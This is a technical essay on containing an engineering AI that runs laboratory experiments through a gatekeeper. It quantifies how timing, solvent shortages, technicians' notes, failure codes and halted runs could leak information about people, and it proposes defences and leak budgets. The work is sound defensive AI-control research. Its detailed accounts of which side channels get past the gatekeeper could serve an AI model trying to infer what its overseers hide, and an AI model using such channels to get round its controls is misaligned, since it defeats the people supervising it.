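The simplest defence is to release every result at a fixed time after the request, even if the technicians finish early. Suppose, with invented figures, that a typical result takes 4 days, that 99% are ready within 14 days and that 99.9% are ready within 30. The AI needs 40 rounds of experiments and plans each round from the results of the last. If the gatekeeper sent results as soon as they were ready, the project would take about 160 days. With a 14-day release it would take 560 days, and with a 30-day release 1,200 days. Waiting 30 days instead of 14 would lower the limit on what delays can reveal from 0.08 to 0.01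 bits per result, which seems too small a gain to justify another 640 days.

The delay matters less if the AI has other work to do. It could design ten parts at once, sending requests for some while it waited on others, so the laboratory would stay busy even though each part still took 560 days.

(Fourteen days is also two human weeks. The builders could draw the exact period at random, say between 14 and 15 days, and keep it for the whole project.)

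Batching means sending the results of several requests together, in the order they were requested, so that the AI can't see which one finished first. The batch has to wait for its slowest result. If each of 24 requests has an independent 1% chance of missing the deadline, at least one will miss it in 1 − 0.99<sup>24</sup> ≈ 21% of batches. Batching still lowers the limit on the leak, from 24 × 0.08 ≈ 1.9 bits for separate answers to 0.75 bits for the batch.

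Padding makes quick jobs look like slow ones. The gatekeeper gives each stage a standard duration, and a technician who finishes early waits before starting the next stage. Records need padding too, because a longer file might show that somebody took extra measurements.

Adding a random delay to each result is an alternative that needs no worst-case deadline, but the AI can average out the randomness. Suppose that requests sent on Fridays take two days longer than others, and the gatekeeper adds a random delay of up to 10 days to every result. The added delay has a standard deviation of about 2.9 days. After 100 Friday requests and 100 others, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4 days, so the two-day effect would be obvious.

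### The pump and predictive mitigation

Computer security researchers have looked for defences that cause less delay. In 1993, Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory developed one called the pump, for use when a low-security computer sends messages to a high-security one. The sender needs an acknowledgement to know that each message arrived, but a malicious program on the high-security computer could leak secrets back by encoding them in the timing of the acknowledgements.

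Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues (1996), in *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes*, give an example in which the program can make each acknowledgement take either 1 or 2 milliseconds. Let N(t) be the number of different sequences that fill exactly t milliseconds. The last acknowledgement took either 1 or 2 milliseconds, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

This is the rule for Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor that approaches (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The capacity is therefore log<sub>2</sub> 1.618 ≈ 0.69 bits per millisecond. By the same calculation, a laboratory that always took either one day or two would have a capacity of 0.69 bits per day.

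The pump sits between the two computers:

1. It receives a message from the sender and stores it.
2. It passes the message to the receiver when the receiver is ready, and keeps a moving average of how long the receiver takes.
3. It acknowledges the message to the sender after a random delay whose mean equals that moving average.

One unusually slow response then has little effect on any acknowledgement, and the sender doesn't have to wait the worst-case time for each one. But Kang and colleagues note that the average delay still reflects the receiver's long-term behaviour. They regard this as an advantage because it keeps the system fast.

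A pump between the AI and the laboratory would hide one technician's slow afternoon, but the AI could still see a slow August or a long holiday closure. This is a serious weakness for an engineering AI, because dependable patterns like these are what its builders most want to hide. The pump can acknowledge a message before the receiver has read it, but a gatekeeper cannot send a yield until someone has measured it, so it would have to build up a stock of finished results. That is possible only if the AI commits to several batches in advance.

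*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes devices that delay a system's outputs to strictly limit the total information their timing can leak. The designer can choose any limit, but a tighter one makes the system slower.

A simple laboratory version would begin by promising a result every 4 days. As long as the laboratory keeps to this schedule, the timing tells the AI nothing new. After a missed deadline, the gatekeeper doubles the interval to 8 days and never shortens it again. Later misses would double it to 16 and then 32 days. If no result ever takes longer than 32 days, there can be at most three misses, and the AI learns only which deadlines they were. A project of 1,000 days has at most 250 deadlines, so the number of possible patterns is at most

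1 + 250 + 31,125 + 2,573,000 ≈ 2.6 million,

where the four terms count the patterns with zero, one, two and three misses. That is about 21 bits for the whole project, less than two results could carry if the AI saw the exact minute of each. If all goes well, the AI waits only 4 days per round. The drawback is that an accident in the first month would double every later wait. The gatekeeper could shorten the interval again after a long run of punctual results, but each change would reveal a little more.

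These bounds hold only if the system follows the schedule. Cock, Ge and colleagues collected 2,000 hours of observations of two timing leaks on seL4, an operating-system kernel that its developers have mathematically proved correct. They regard timing leaks as still beyond formal analysis, so engineers have to measure them. A laboratory is much less predictable than a kernel, so its builders would also have to measure its timing leaks.

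### Samples that age while they wait

Removing every timestamp and fixing every release time does not hide the lab's working schedule if the samples change while they wait. Suppose the finished DNA bars slowly fall apart in the refrigerator before they go onto the gel, losing only 0.001 of their yield per hour. Bars that finish folding at 6 p.m. on Tuesday wait 14 hours, until 8 a.m. on Wednesday, and lose 0.014. Bars that finish at 6 p.m. on Friday wait 62 hours, until 8 a.m. on Monday, and lose 0.062. The difference of 0.048 is more than twice the random error of 0.02 assumed earlier, so an AI could detect the weekend from the yields alone.

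The remedy is to make the wait constant. If the laboratory folds bars only from Monday to Thursday, every sample can wait exactly 14 hours, whereas a standard wait of three days would mean measuring on Saturday any bars that finished on Wednesday. The Monday-to-Thursday schedule loses one day's folding in five, plus the days before public holidays. A robot that measured at any hour would avoid this loss, provided it was never too busy, as Ginkgo's laboratory sometimes was.

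### The acetonitrile shortage

Acetonitrile is a common solvent in liquid chromatography, which separates molecules by washing them through a packed column. Laboratories use it to check drug purity, among many other things, and makers of synthetic DNA also use it. In the autumn of 2008 it became hard to buy. According to Scienceline, research groups at Princeton University received emails telling them to conserve their stocks, and by early 2009 supplies were "essentially exhausted". LCGC's *Acetonitrile-Free Chromatographic Methodology* reports that some prices rose to as much as six to eight times their earlier level, and offers a substitute method for one food test.

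The causes of the acetonitrile shortage lay outside laboratories. AIChE's *Business Update* (2022) explains that most acetonitrile is a by-product, formed in small amounts when manufacturers react propylene with oxygen and ammonia to make acrylonitrile, an ingredient of plastics. PCI's *INEOS Innovation Eases Acetonitrile Shortage* reports that demand for cars, appliances and electronic goods collapsed in the recession, so manufacturers made less of both chemicals. LCGC's *The Acetonitrile Shortage* adds two other commonly cited causes, Hurricane Ike and the shutdown of a very large producer in China. Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that Chinese authorities had closed factories around Beijing to clean the air for the 2008 Olympics.

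Suppose an engineering AI had been asking for purity checks on its DNA strands at the time, and the laboratory had replaced acetonitrile with methanol. Molecules pass through the column at different speeds in methanol than in acetonitrile, and methanol absorbs more ultraviolet light at short wavelengths. The AI would have seen the change at once if it received the raw detector traces, but if it received only a single purity figure for each strand, it might have noticed a small shift or nothing.

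An AI that had learned industrial chemistry might know that acetonitrile comes from acrylonitrile plants. It could have guessed that somebody makes plastic on a large scale and had recently made less of it. That guess requires a lot of knowledge that isn't in the records. Jay Conrad, a chemist at Princeton, told Scienceline, "I never really thought about where acetonitrile came from until I couldn't get any." Even with that knowledge, the AI could not have worked out whether the cause was a storm, a sporting event or a recession, because all three have the same effect in the tube.

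Repeated events would reveal more than a single one. In 2017, Hurricane Harvey stopped a Texas plant that its owner had called the largest acrylonitrile plant in the world, according to Chemjobber (2017), a chemistry blog. An AI that ran for many years might find that certain solvents become scarce mainly in late summer. That pattern would contain information about people as well as the planet, because it depends on both hurricanes and the concentration of chemical plants on one coast.

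### Repairs, tariffs and laws since 2025

Acetonitrile supply is still fragile. *Bullish Momentum Continues for U.S. Acetonitrile Exports Heading into Q3 2025* (Fernandes, 2025) reports that an INEOS plant at Green Lake, Texas, closed for repairs from 21 to 29 May 2025, and that traders then had less acetonitrile to sell. The report, from a company that sells price data, describes a tight market and rising prices rather than another severe shortage.

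Governments can also force substitutions. R&D World's *Lab equipment is 23.5% more expensive than it was in January 2020* reports that by April 2025 American tariffs on laboratory goods from China had reached as much as 145%. A laboratory that switched to another maker's tubes or filters because of the tariffs might get slightly different measurements.

Safety rules could reveal more about people than shortages do. Laboratories widely use the solvent dichloromethane to extract chemicals from mixtures. *Trends in lab sustainability* (Buntz, 2026) explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most consumer uses of it in 2024 because of links to cancer and nerve damage. Laboratories may continue to use it if they keep its concentration in the air workers breathe below 2 parts per million, averaged over eight hours, which many find difficult. In November 2025 the agency extended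 non-federal laboratories' deadlines to 9 November 2026 for starting to monitor and February 2027 for meeting the limit.

A laboratory might reasonably stop using dichloromethane because of its health risks. An AI that saw the change would learn only that something had made a good solvent unavailable. But if other solvents disappeared over the years for similar reasons, the list of missing materials would gradually show what harms human bodies. An engineering AI's builders should therefore leave out any material that regulators seem likely to restrict during the project.

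### Hiding a change of supplier

The most thorough defence is to buy enough of every material before the project starts, so that the AI never sees a new delivery. A laboratory with two years' supply of acetonitrile in 2008 would probably not have noticed the shortage. The builders would have to guess how much they need, pay for it in advance and store it safely. Enzymes are harder to stockpile because many lose activity even in a freezer. No one can stockpile DNA strands that the AI has not yet designed, but the laboratory could stock the chemical building blocks and make the strands itself.

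When the gatekeeper has to reorder a material, it can specify measured properties instead of a product, just as the AI's own requests do. A new lot would have to match the old one in properties such as water content, purity and light absorption. In April 2026, MilliporeSigma launched acetonitrile, methanol and ethanol made from renewable feedstocks, and said that laboratories could use them without redeveloping their methods (MilliporeSigma, 2026). If the company is right, the change of origin would not alter the usual measured properties. An AI that could request a sensitive enough measurement might still detect the change, because recently living material contains a trace of radioactive carbon-14, which fossil carbon lost long ago.

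Enzymes need a stricter check because cells produce them and lots can differ in activity. Before switching, the gatekeeper can run a bridging test, in which technicians prepare the same reference designs with the old and new lots side by side. The gatekeeper then adjusts the amount of enzyme, or corrects later yields, until the results from the two lots agree. With a random error of 0.02 per tube and n tubes from each lot, the standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2/n). Reducing it to 0.003 takes about 89 tubes from each lot, or 178 in all, which is more than seven 24-sample requests' worth. The laboratory also has to keep some of the old lot for the test, and the correction may be wrong for designs that respond to the enzyme differently from the references.

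When a substitution makes a difference to the chemistry that the gatekeeper can't remove, the gatekeeper should report it only as a change in a physical parameter, for example that the solvent now contains 0.03% water instead of 0.01%. The AI can use that figure to interpret its yields, and non-human experimenters who opened the same bottle would report the same figure. The record should omit the supplier, the price and the reason for the change.

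### When many materials change at once

These measures hide the reason for each change better than they hide its date. Suppose a laboratory uses 20 materials, and each has an independent 5% chance of changing in any month. Five or more would change in the same month about once every 32 years. If the AI saw this happen twice in three years, it could be fairly sure that the changes had a common cause outside the chemistry.

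A laboratory that buys fresh materials every month may have to replace several at about the same time when chemical production falls. C&EN's *Facts & Figures* (2009) describes such a fall across North America, Europe and many parts of Asia in 2008. In the United States, two hurricanes caused a particularly large dip that September, and two others had a similar effect in 2005.

The gatekeeper could use reserves to control when these changes happen. Before the project starts, a program could draw a random date for switching each material to a new lot, and the gatekeeper would store enough to last until that date, whatever happened in the market. The AI would then see changes at times unrelated to deliveries, much as it sees results at fixed times unrelated to working hours.

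This works only while the reserves last. Conrad noticed the acetonitrile shortage in October 2008, and INEOS was still announcing measures to ease it in December 2009, so a six-month reserve could have run out. The gatekeeper would then have had to accept a substitute ahead of schedule or stop the experiments that needed acetonitrile, and the AI would have noticed either.

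## What do written notes and failure reports reveal?

Suppose a technician attaches the note "left on bench over lunch" to variant 17 of the DNA bars. The useful physical fact is that the sample spent two hours at room temperature, which may explain its low yield. But the note also reveals that people carry the samples by hand and can forget one, and that they stop work to eat at a regular time. The word "left" suggests that somebody broke a rule about where the sample belonged, and the writer did not say who.

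An engineering AI that learned chemistry from textbooks can read, so it could find out from a single note that the people running its experiments take a lunch break. Thousands of yields would give it only weak evidence of this.

### What a text reveals about its writer

Language models have become good at working out who wrote a text. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to a language-model agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 users (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their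 real names are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous. The agent also named 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing, although the researchers had to judge those matches by hand.

As with the hospital event logs, an engineering AI would lack the outside knowledge to name a technician, but such studies do measure how much information remains in a text after someone tries to clean it.

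A writer's condition is easier to detect than a name, because detecting it takes no outside knowledge. In *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023) used notes from 129,228 emergency visits to one academic hospital. They trained a simple statistical model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the previous seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. The model used only features such as the note's length, how predictable its wording was and the kinds of words it contained. Given one note of each sort, it would pick the busier doctor's note about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores were also higher for overnight shifts and for notes that doctors wrote after seeing many patients, though it had not been trained to detect either.

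Sixty per cent is a weak signal. But Hsu and colleagues worked out each doctor's workload from the notes' authors and times, so the records supplied both the clues and the answers to train on. A gatekeeper who removed authors and times would at least keep those answers from an AI.

### Masking names and rewriting sentences

Cleaning a text usually starts with redaction, in which software finds and masks names, places, dates and similar items. To test it on texts whose subjects they knew for certain, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a language model write 822 invented interviews based on public facts about real people who had answered questions on Reddit. They then tried several defences, including redaction, on 143 interviews whose subject at least one of 12 attacking models or settings had already identified.

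On average, the attackers identified 75.1% of the subjects from the untreated interviews, 62.0% after redaction, and 45.9% after redaction followed by a machine paraphrase. At least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the redacted interviews. Wen and Li explain that ordinary phrases made people identifiable, such as a description of a job together with a project and a time period. The lunch note could identify someone in the same way, and redaction software would probably leave it unchanged because it contains no name, place or date.

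Masked details can also leak. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that in a trial of 100 queries, a language model recovered 1.53% of the values hidden behind visible placeholders and none of those replaced with realistic substitutes. Wen and Li cut the attackers' average success to 34.2% by replacing true details with plausible false ones. Some of the attackers noticed the contradictions but dismissed them as transcription errors. A gatekeeper couldn't use this method safely, though, because a false detail about a sample could mislead the AI about the chemistry.

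*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) compared more treatments on 53 real interviews whose subjects an AI agent had already identified. The ranges below span the results for three attacking models. "Content kept" is the share of useful information that a judging model could still recover.

| Treatment | Subjects still identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
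| Redaction | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight personal attributes | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide those eight and others chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Rewriting with differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |

The eight attributes were age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. Software rewrote each interview until a language model could no longer infer these attributes, but the attackers still identified about a fifth of the subjects. They identified fewer when the software also hid clues specific to each interview. A fixed list of forbidden facts evidently leaves gaps, which supports listing the information allowed through instead.

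Differential privacy's mathematical guarantee applied here to each word or word fragment separately. With ε = 10, changing one of them can make a given output up to e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times more likely, and these factors multiply over a sentence. The guarantee for a whole sentence was therefore extremely weak, even though the method destroyed the text.

Paraphrasing hides a writer's identity better. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, had an AI writing assistant rewrite blog posts by 50 authors for clarity and professionalism. A program that recognises writing style correctly attributed 81.5% of the original posts but only 15% of the rewritten ones. For news articles, accuracy fell only from 71% to 70%, because each journalist covered a particular subject and rewriting didn't change it. Similarly, if one technician always purifies the strands and another always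 runs the gels, their notes would still cover different subjects after an AI rephrased them, which could reveal who wrote each one.

Even for blogs, rewriting only partly hid who the author was. When Malik and Awan pooled several rewritten posts by the same author, the program picked the right author out of 20 about half the time, compared with 5% by guessing. The program had learned each author's style from original posts. An engineering AI would see only rewritten notes and could learn whatever differences between authors remained in them, which Malik and Awan did not test.

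Leaving the notes unchanged and telling the AI to disregard anything about people would take even less work, but it would not help builders who want an engineering AI not to have the information at all. Wen and Li tried a similar instruction, and it reduced the average rate of correct identification to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the correct name had already turned up in its searches.

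### A closed vocabulary of physical events

The gatekeeper can also translate each note into an entry from a closed vocabulary, a fixed list of physical events that the builders write before the project starts. Here is what four treatments would do to the lunch note.

| Treatment | What the AI receives | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | The AI may blame the design for the low yield |
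| Redaction | "left on bench over lunch" | Everything about people survives |
| Machine paraphrase | "The sample remained on the work surface during the midday break." | The same facts survive in other words |
| Closed vocabulary | "Held at 293–299 K for 1.5–3 hours" | The translator still has choices to make |

(Deletion has to remove the whole field, since an empty box on some records and not on others would show that somebody had written something.)

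Of the treatments that let anything through, only the closed vocabulary gives a limit that is easy to count and small enough to be useful. Suppose it has nine temperature bands and seven duration bands. There are then 63 ways to report that a sample waited, or 64 possible entries including "no event", so one entry can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> 64 = 6 bits, whatever the technician wrote. A text as long as the original 24-character note, using 26 letters and a space, could carry up to 24 × log<sub>2</sub> 27 ≈ 114 bits. The builders can also read all 64 entries in advance, which would be impossible with every possible paraphrase.

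The six-bit limit restricts how much information can leak, but that information could still be about people. If "held at 293–299 K for 1.5–3 hours" appeared mostly in the middle of a batch, it would reveal a midday interruption as clearly as the word "lunch" would, though not that anyone was eating.

The translator's judgement also leaks information about people. The translator has to decide whether an 80-minute wait deserves an entry, and may omit more of these waits when tired. Where two entries fit the same accident, a translator might unknowingly use one for a friend's mistakes and the other for everybody else's. A program that used a temperature sensor and a scanner on the tubes would avoid most of this, because it would apply the same threshold to every sample. For events that no sensor records, such as a cloudy tube, the gatekeeper could rank the entries so that only one is correct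 for each event, and have two people translate each note independently without knowing who wrote it.

The vocabulary shows what its writers expected to go wrong. Like the request form, it should stay unchanged throughout the project, because an entry added soon after an accident could reveal that the accident happened.

### What a failure form reveals without names

Many institutions report failures on tick-box forms. The structure of these forms carries information about responsibility, law and priorities, even though they look safer than notes. The best evidence comes from hospitals and should be applied to laboratories with some care, since hospital incidents involve patients.

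English hospitals send reports of safety incidents to a national database. *Patient Safety Incidents Involving Sick Children in Primary Care* describes the form, which has coded fields, including one for severity, and three free-text boxes for what happened, why, and how somebody could have prevented it. The last two boxes would be revealing even if blank, because they make sense only if failures have causes that somebody could have acted on, and if somebody wants to know who that was. Staff seem to read them this way. In one study reviewed in *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, many participants from mental health services believed that the reports mainly served to assign blame.

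The number of incident reports in each severity grade can reflect reporting laws. In England and Wales, reporting became mandatory in June 2010 for incidents that caused severe harm or death but stayed voluntary for less serious ones, according to *A cross-sectional mixed methods study protocol to generate learning*. Someone who saw only the monthly count for each grade might notice that only the two highest grades changed at that date, and suspect that a rule was the cause.

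Severity grades also depend on what people value. Suppose a laboratory's form graded a small spill of dichloromethane as serious and the loss of all 24 samples as minor. The spill did not affect the experiment, so its grade must reflect some other concern, and an AI could begin to suspect that the solvent harms whoever does the grading. The amount of detail may also reveal people's concerns. If a report gave broken equipment one line and a late delivery a full page with dates and order numbers, the writer was presumably preparing for a dispute about money.

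*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5.88 million of these reports from a decade. Clinicians had about three times the odds of other staff of reporting a death, so a report can contain a clue to the writer's job even without a name or job title. For example, if clinicians wrote a quarter of all reports, they would have written about half of those reporting a death.

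Hospital staff filled in the severity field in 99% of the reports, but the reporter's type of job in only 16%. The job field was optional, so those who left it blank were not necessarily hiding who they were, but the difference does show which facts the institution insisted on.

Even the number of reports partly reflects the people who file them. Howell and colleagues counted 66,931 reports from 2003 to 2005 and more than a million in a single year by 2013, and attribute the growth to the emphasis on safety and staff's willingness to report. Hospitals tended to report more where staff said their employer encouraged it, and less where staff said it punished people involved in incidents, though both correlations were weak (0.26 and −0.18). The reporting rate had no significant association with patients' death rates, so an AI that used these counts to judge how often things went wrong would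 mostly be measuring workplace culture.

### Missing results

If a gatekeeper dropped the failure form and left out results that failed, the AI would still see which ones were missing. Statisticians call this informative missingness when the reason for a gap is related to what someone wants to know.

Suppose technicians don't measure tubes that have turned cloudy. The blank results then show which designs clump together, which is a fact about DNA. But whether a faintly cloudy tube gets measured depends on the technician's patience, and there might be more blanks on Friday afternoons. If the gatekeeper withheld results that looked dangerous, the gaps would gradually reveal what people fear, much as refusing requests would.

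It is possible to work out how much failures could reveal. Suppose 10% of requests fail.

- With a single code, "no valid result", the AI learns only whether the request failed. By the same formula as for missed deadlines, that carries about 0.47 bits per request.
- With 32 equally likely failure codes, each failure carries another log<sub>2</sub> 32 = 5 bits. Since only one request in ten fails, this adds 0.5 bits on average, for a total of about 0.97.

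Much of this may be legitimate physical information that the AI asked for, such as whether a design clumps. In the earlier example of a careful and a careless technician, only 0.014 of the 0.61 bits in each result were about the technician.

How the codes group failures matters more than how many codes there are. Suppose 8% of designs fail whoever makes them, and accidents ruin 2% of the careful technician's tubes and 12% of the careless one's. If one code covers every failure, each tube reveals about 0.013 bits about which of the two prepared it. Giving accidents their own code is more helpful, but it more than doubles the leak, to about 0.031 bits, because that code is six times as common for the careless technician. If the gatekeeper could recognise every accident and repeat the tube, without reporting it, until no accident occurred, the leak would fall to zero, since 8% of designs would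 fail for both technicians.

### Runs that stop early

A run that stops halfway can reveal more than a single missing result. *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) studies programs that hold a secret number while printing public ones. Several respected checking tools ignored leaks that came only from whether a program finished, and other researchers had often argued that such a leak revealed at most one bit.

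One counterexample is a program that counts up from zero and prints each number. When it reaches the secret, it enters an endless loop and prints nothing more. A crash works equally well. The tools accept this program because no printed number is calculated from the secret, but the last number printed is the secret. In an experiment, the method leaked a 32-bit secret in under six seconds on an ordinary processor.

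The same thing can happen in a laboratory without any programming. Suppose the AI lists 24 designs from easiest to hardest, and the technicians work down the list until they give up. Each yield they report may contain no information about them, but the number of yields reflects their skill or patience. They can stop at any of 25 points, including before the first tube, so where they stop can convey up to log<sub>2</sub> 25 ≈ 4.6 bits.

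Askarov and colleagues also proved a limit on this kind of leak. An attacker can do no better than try every possible secret in turn, so each extra bit doubles the time, and a 128-bit encryption key is out of reach. The limit offers little protection here, because it is only strong for secrets that are long and random. The length of a shift or the number of attempts before somebody gives up has perhaps a few dozen plausible values.

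The gatekeeper can prevent most of the leak by holding back the batch's results until every variant has either a yield or a failure code. If the laboratory abandons the run, the AI receives no results from it, so it learns that the batch failed but not where the work stopped. Randomizing the order of work, which the gatekeeper must do anyway to hide differences between technicians, also prevents the AI from arranging its designs by difficulty.

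### A failure record for the DNA bars

Suppose laboratory staff write in an internal report that variant 17 showed no band on the gel and had been left on the bench over lunch. They grade the severity as minor, give a staff shortage as the cause, and suggest reminding everyone about the refrigerator to prevent a repeat. The laboratory should keep this report because its managers need it, but the AI's record needs only one entry for variant 17, in the same format as those for the other 23 variants. The entry is either a yield or one of three failure codes: "clumped", "fell apart before measurement" or "no bars formed". It has no severity grade or free text, and "other" is not an available code because people would use it according to personal preference.

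| What happened | What the gatekeeper does | What the AI receives |
|---|---|---|
| The logs are normal and the bars clump in two separate tubes | Reports the physical cause | "Clumped" |
| Somebody dropped the tube | Has it made again | The new yield |
| The sample stood on the bench for two hours, and there is enough DNA to repeat it | Has it made again | The new yield |
| The same, but there is no DNA left | Reports the physical condition | The measured yield, with "held at 293–299 K for 1.5–3 hours" |
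| There are no bars, and the logs do not explain why | Has the other technician repeat it | The new yield, or "no bars formed" if both tubes fail |

If the AI wants to know how two hours on the bench affects its bars, it can request an experiment in which samples wait for two hours, and the result will be about DNA alone. The gatekeeper should use the entry for an accidental wait as rarely as possible, because accidents reflect the staff's habits.

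The last row of the table covers the hardest case, in which nobody can separate the physical cause from the human one. With the invented rates above, a sound design tested once by each technician would fail twice by accident with probability 0.02 × 0.12, or 0.24%. This probability is the same whichever technician goes first, so the AI can't infer the order from the code. If the gatekeeper gave the repeat to the same technician, the probability would be 0.04% for the careful one and 1.44% for the careless one, and the code would be a clue to which of them ran the tests.

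About 14% of the tubes, or three or four in a batch of 24, would fail the first time and need repeating. The fixed release time has to allow for these repeats so that the AI cannot tell they took place.

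## How much could an AI learn from small leaks over thousands of experiments?

In the earlier example of a careful and a careless technician, one pass/fail result reveals only about 0.014 bits about who ran the test. But OpenAI's project at Ginkgo tested more than 29,000 mixtures, and an engineering AI might receive as many results. The danger depends on how many bits about people reach the AI in total and on what the AI could conclude from them. The total can be calculated, at least in simple cases, but people have long disagreed about what a very capable reasoner could do with those bits.

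### Telling two technicians apart

Suppose one technician ran a long series of tests, and an observer wants to know whether it was the careful one, whose tests fail 10% of the time, or the careless one, whose tests fail 20% of the time. The number of results the observer needs depends on how much the two technicians' results overlap. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures this overlap. For each possible result, multiply the two technicians' probabilities and take the square root, then add the answers:

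√(0.10 × 0.20) + √(0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.98995.

Two identical technicians would score 1. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) explains that overlaps of this kind multiply when results are independent, so after n results the overlap is 0.98995<sup>n</sup>. If both technicians were equally likely at the start, the best possible guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the overlap. Setting ½ × 0.98995<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.01 gives

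n = ln 50 / 0.0101 ≈ 387.

About 390 results, or 17 batches of 24, are therefore enough to identify the technician with at most a 1% chance of error. This is a cautious bound, and a normal approximation suggests that roughly 270 would do. No method could do it with fewer than 64, because each result carries too few bits. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, proved that for error rates like this one, the number of results needed is within a constant factor of the initial uncertainty divided by the bits per result. Here that ratio is 1/0.014, or about 70, so the bits per result give a fair idea of how many results it takes to reveal a secret.

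Yields can give a technician away sooner. Suppose that the two technicians' pipetting makes their yields differ by 0.01 (1%), and that each yield has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 (2%). The average of n yields has a standard error of 0.02/√n. The observer picks the technician whose usual level is closer to the average, and is wrong if the average strays more than halfway to the other level, a distance of 0.005. That happens 1% of the time when

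0.005 = 2.326 × 0.02/√n, so n ≈ 87.

Fewer than four batches would be enough. If the difference between the technicians were half as large, the observer would need four times as many results, or about 350.

### What the calculations assume

Both calculations treat the results as independent, but results from one batch often share part of their error, for example because they used the same bottle of solution. If the errors within each batch of 24 had a correlation of 0.1, the observer would need about 290 yields instead of 87.

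The calculations also assume that the observer knows both technicians' profiles and only has to choose between them. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) considers an observer who knows only a range for each profile and must allow for the two profiles in those ranges that are hardest to tell apart. If the careful technician's failure rate could be from 8% to 13% and the careless one's from 17% to 22%, the hardest pair is 13% and 17%. The same bound then rises from about 390 results to about 2,500. If the ranges overlapped, no number of results would be guaranteed to tell the technicians apart.

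An engineering AI would start with no profiles, but it might be able to work them out. Suppose the two technicians alternate weeks, each producing 240 results in a week. The weekly failure rates would cluster around 10% and 20%, with a standard deviation of only two or three percentage points within each cluster. The AI could see that there were two kinds of week without knowing what a technician was.

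This works only because one technician does all the work for a week. The earlier calculations also assume one technician throughout. If the technician could change from one test to the next, the AI would have to guess who ran each test from a single result.

### Fixed secrets and fresh ones

Cryptographers face the same problem when an attacker repeatedly measures how long a device takes to use its secret key. In *Formally Bounding the Side-Channel Leakage in Unknown-Message Attacks* (2008), Backes and Köpf calculated how much such an attacker learns if the key stays the same while the messages vary at random. For one circuit, the first measurement revealed almost half of the information about the key. Later measurements added much less, but the whole key eventually leaked. Blinding, a standard defence that randomises each message before the device processes it, slowed the leak but did not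 stop it.

A technician's pipetting habit is a fixed secret like the key, and random error in the yields only slows its discovery.

Backes and Köpf also proved that even with unlimited measurements, an observer learns only how likely each observation is, so it can never distinguish two keys that produce the same probabilities. In one of their examples, each measurement reveals one bit of the key, chosen at random, without revealing its position. The observer eventually learns how many ones the key contains, but not where they are. For a 24-bit key, that count provides only about 3.3 of the 24 bits of information.

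The random list that assigns 12 of the 24 tubes to each technician can work in a similar way. If the gatekeeper kept one list for the whole project, sample 17 would always belong to the same technician, and the AI could work out which one from about 390 batches. With a fresh list for every request, what the AI learns about one list doesn't help it with the next. An AI that ordered 24 copies of one design each time would see an average of 3.6 failures per batch. The only sign that the technicians had different failure rates would be that the number of failures had a variance of 3.00 instead of the 3.06 expected if every tube had the same 15% chance of failure. Telling those two values apart with a 1% error rate would take more than 100,000 batches.

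Fresh randomisation hides which person did what, but the AI can still learn how the staff perform as a group, including their average failure rate of 15%.

### Setting and spending a leak budget

A leak budget is the most that the builders will let the AI learn about people during the whole project. Mutual information is convenient for this because it adds up. For a given series of requests,

I(H; Y<sub>1</sub>, …, Y<sub>n</sub>) = I(H; Y<sub>1</sub>) + I(H; Y<sub>2</sub> | Y<sub>1</sub>) + … + I(H; Y<sub>n</sub> | Y<sub>1</sub>, …, Y<sub>n−1</sub>).

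Each term is the information one more record adds to the records before it. If the builders can limit every term, whatever the AI has already seen and chosen to ask, the total cannot exceed the sum of the limits. *Observer-Quotient Security* (2026) bounds the timing leaks of an encryption system in a similar way, with a term for each query by an observer who adapts to earlier answers. It adds another term for errors in the measured timing profile. Laboratory builders would need a similar but generous allowance for error, since they will surely misjudge some of their leaks.

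The table shows a possible budget for 250 batches of DNA bars, or 6,000 results. It reuses invented figures from earlier, including a shared shift in the yields with a standard deviation of 0.01, and pessimistically assumes that the AI already knows every design's true yield.

| What the AI receives | Most it could reveal in the whole project |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of permitted operations | 400 bits, which the builders can inspect in advance |
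| Release times that slip at most three times | 21 bits |
| Yields, with the same staff throughout | 5 bits about the staff's shared shift |
| Yields, with new staff for every batch | 350 bits, or 1.4 bits about each batch's shift |
| Three failure codes, if the AI repeats one design | 35 bits about any fact that never changes |

The two rows for yields show why a single total is misleading. Changing the staff between batches raises the total from 5 bits to 350, but is probably safer, because each 1.4 bits describe a shift that is gone by the next batch. Builders should set a strict limit for every lasting fact and count short-lived facts separately.

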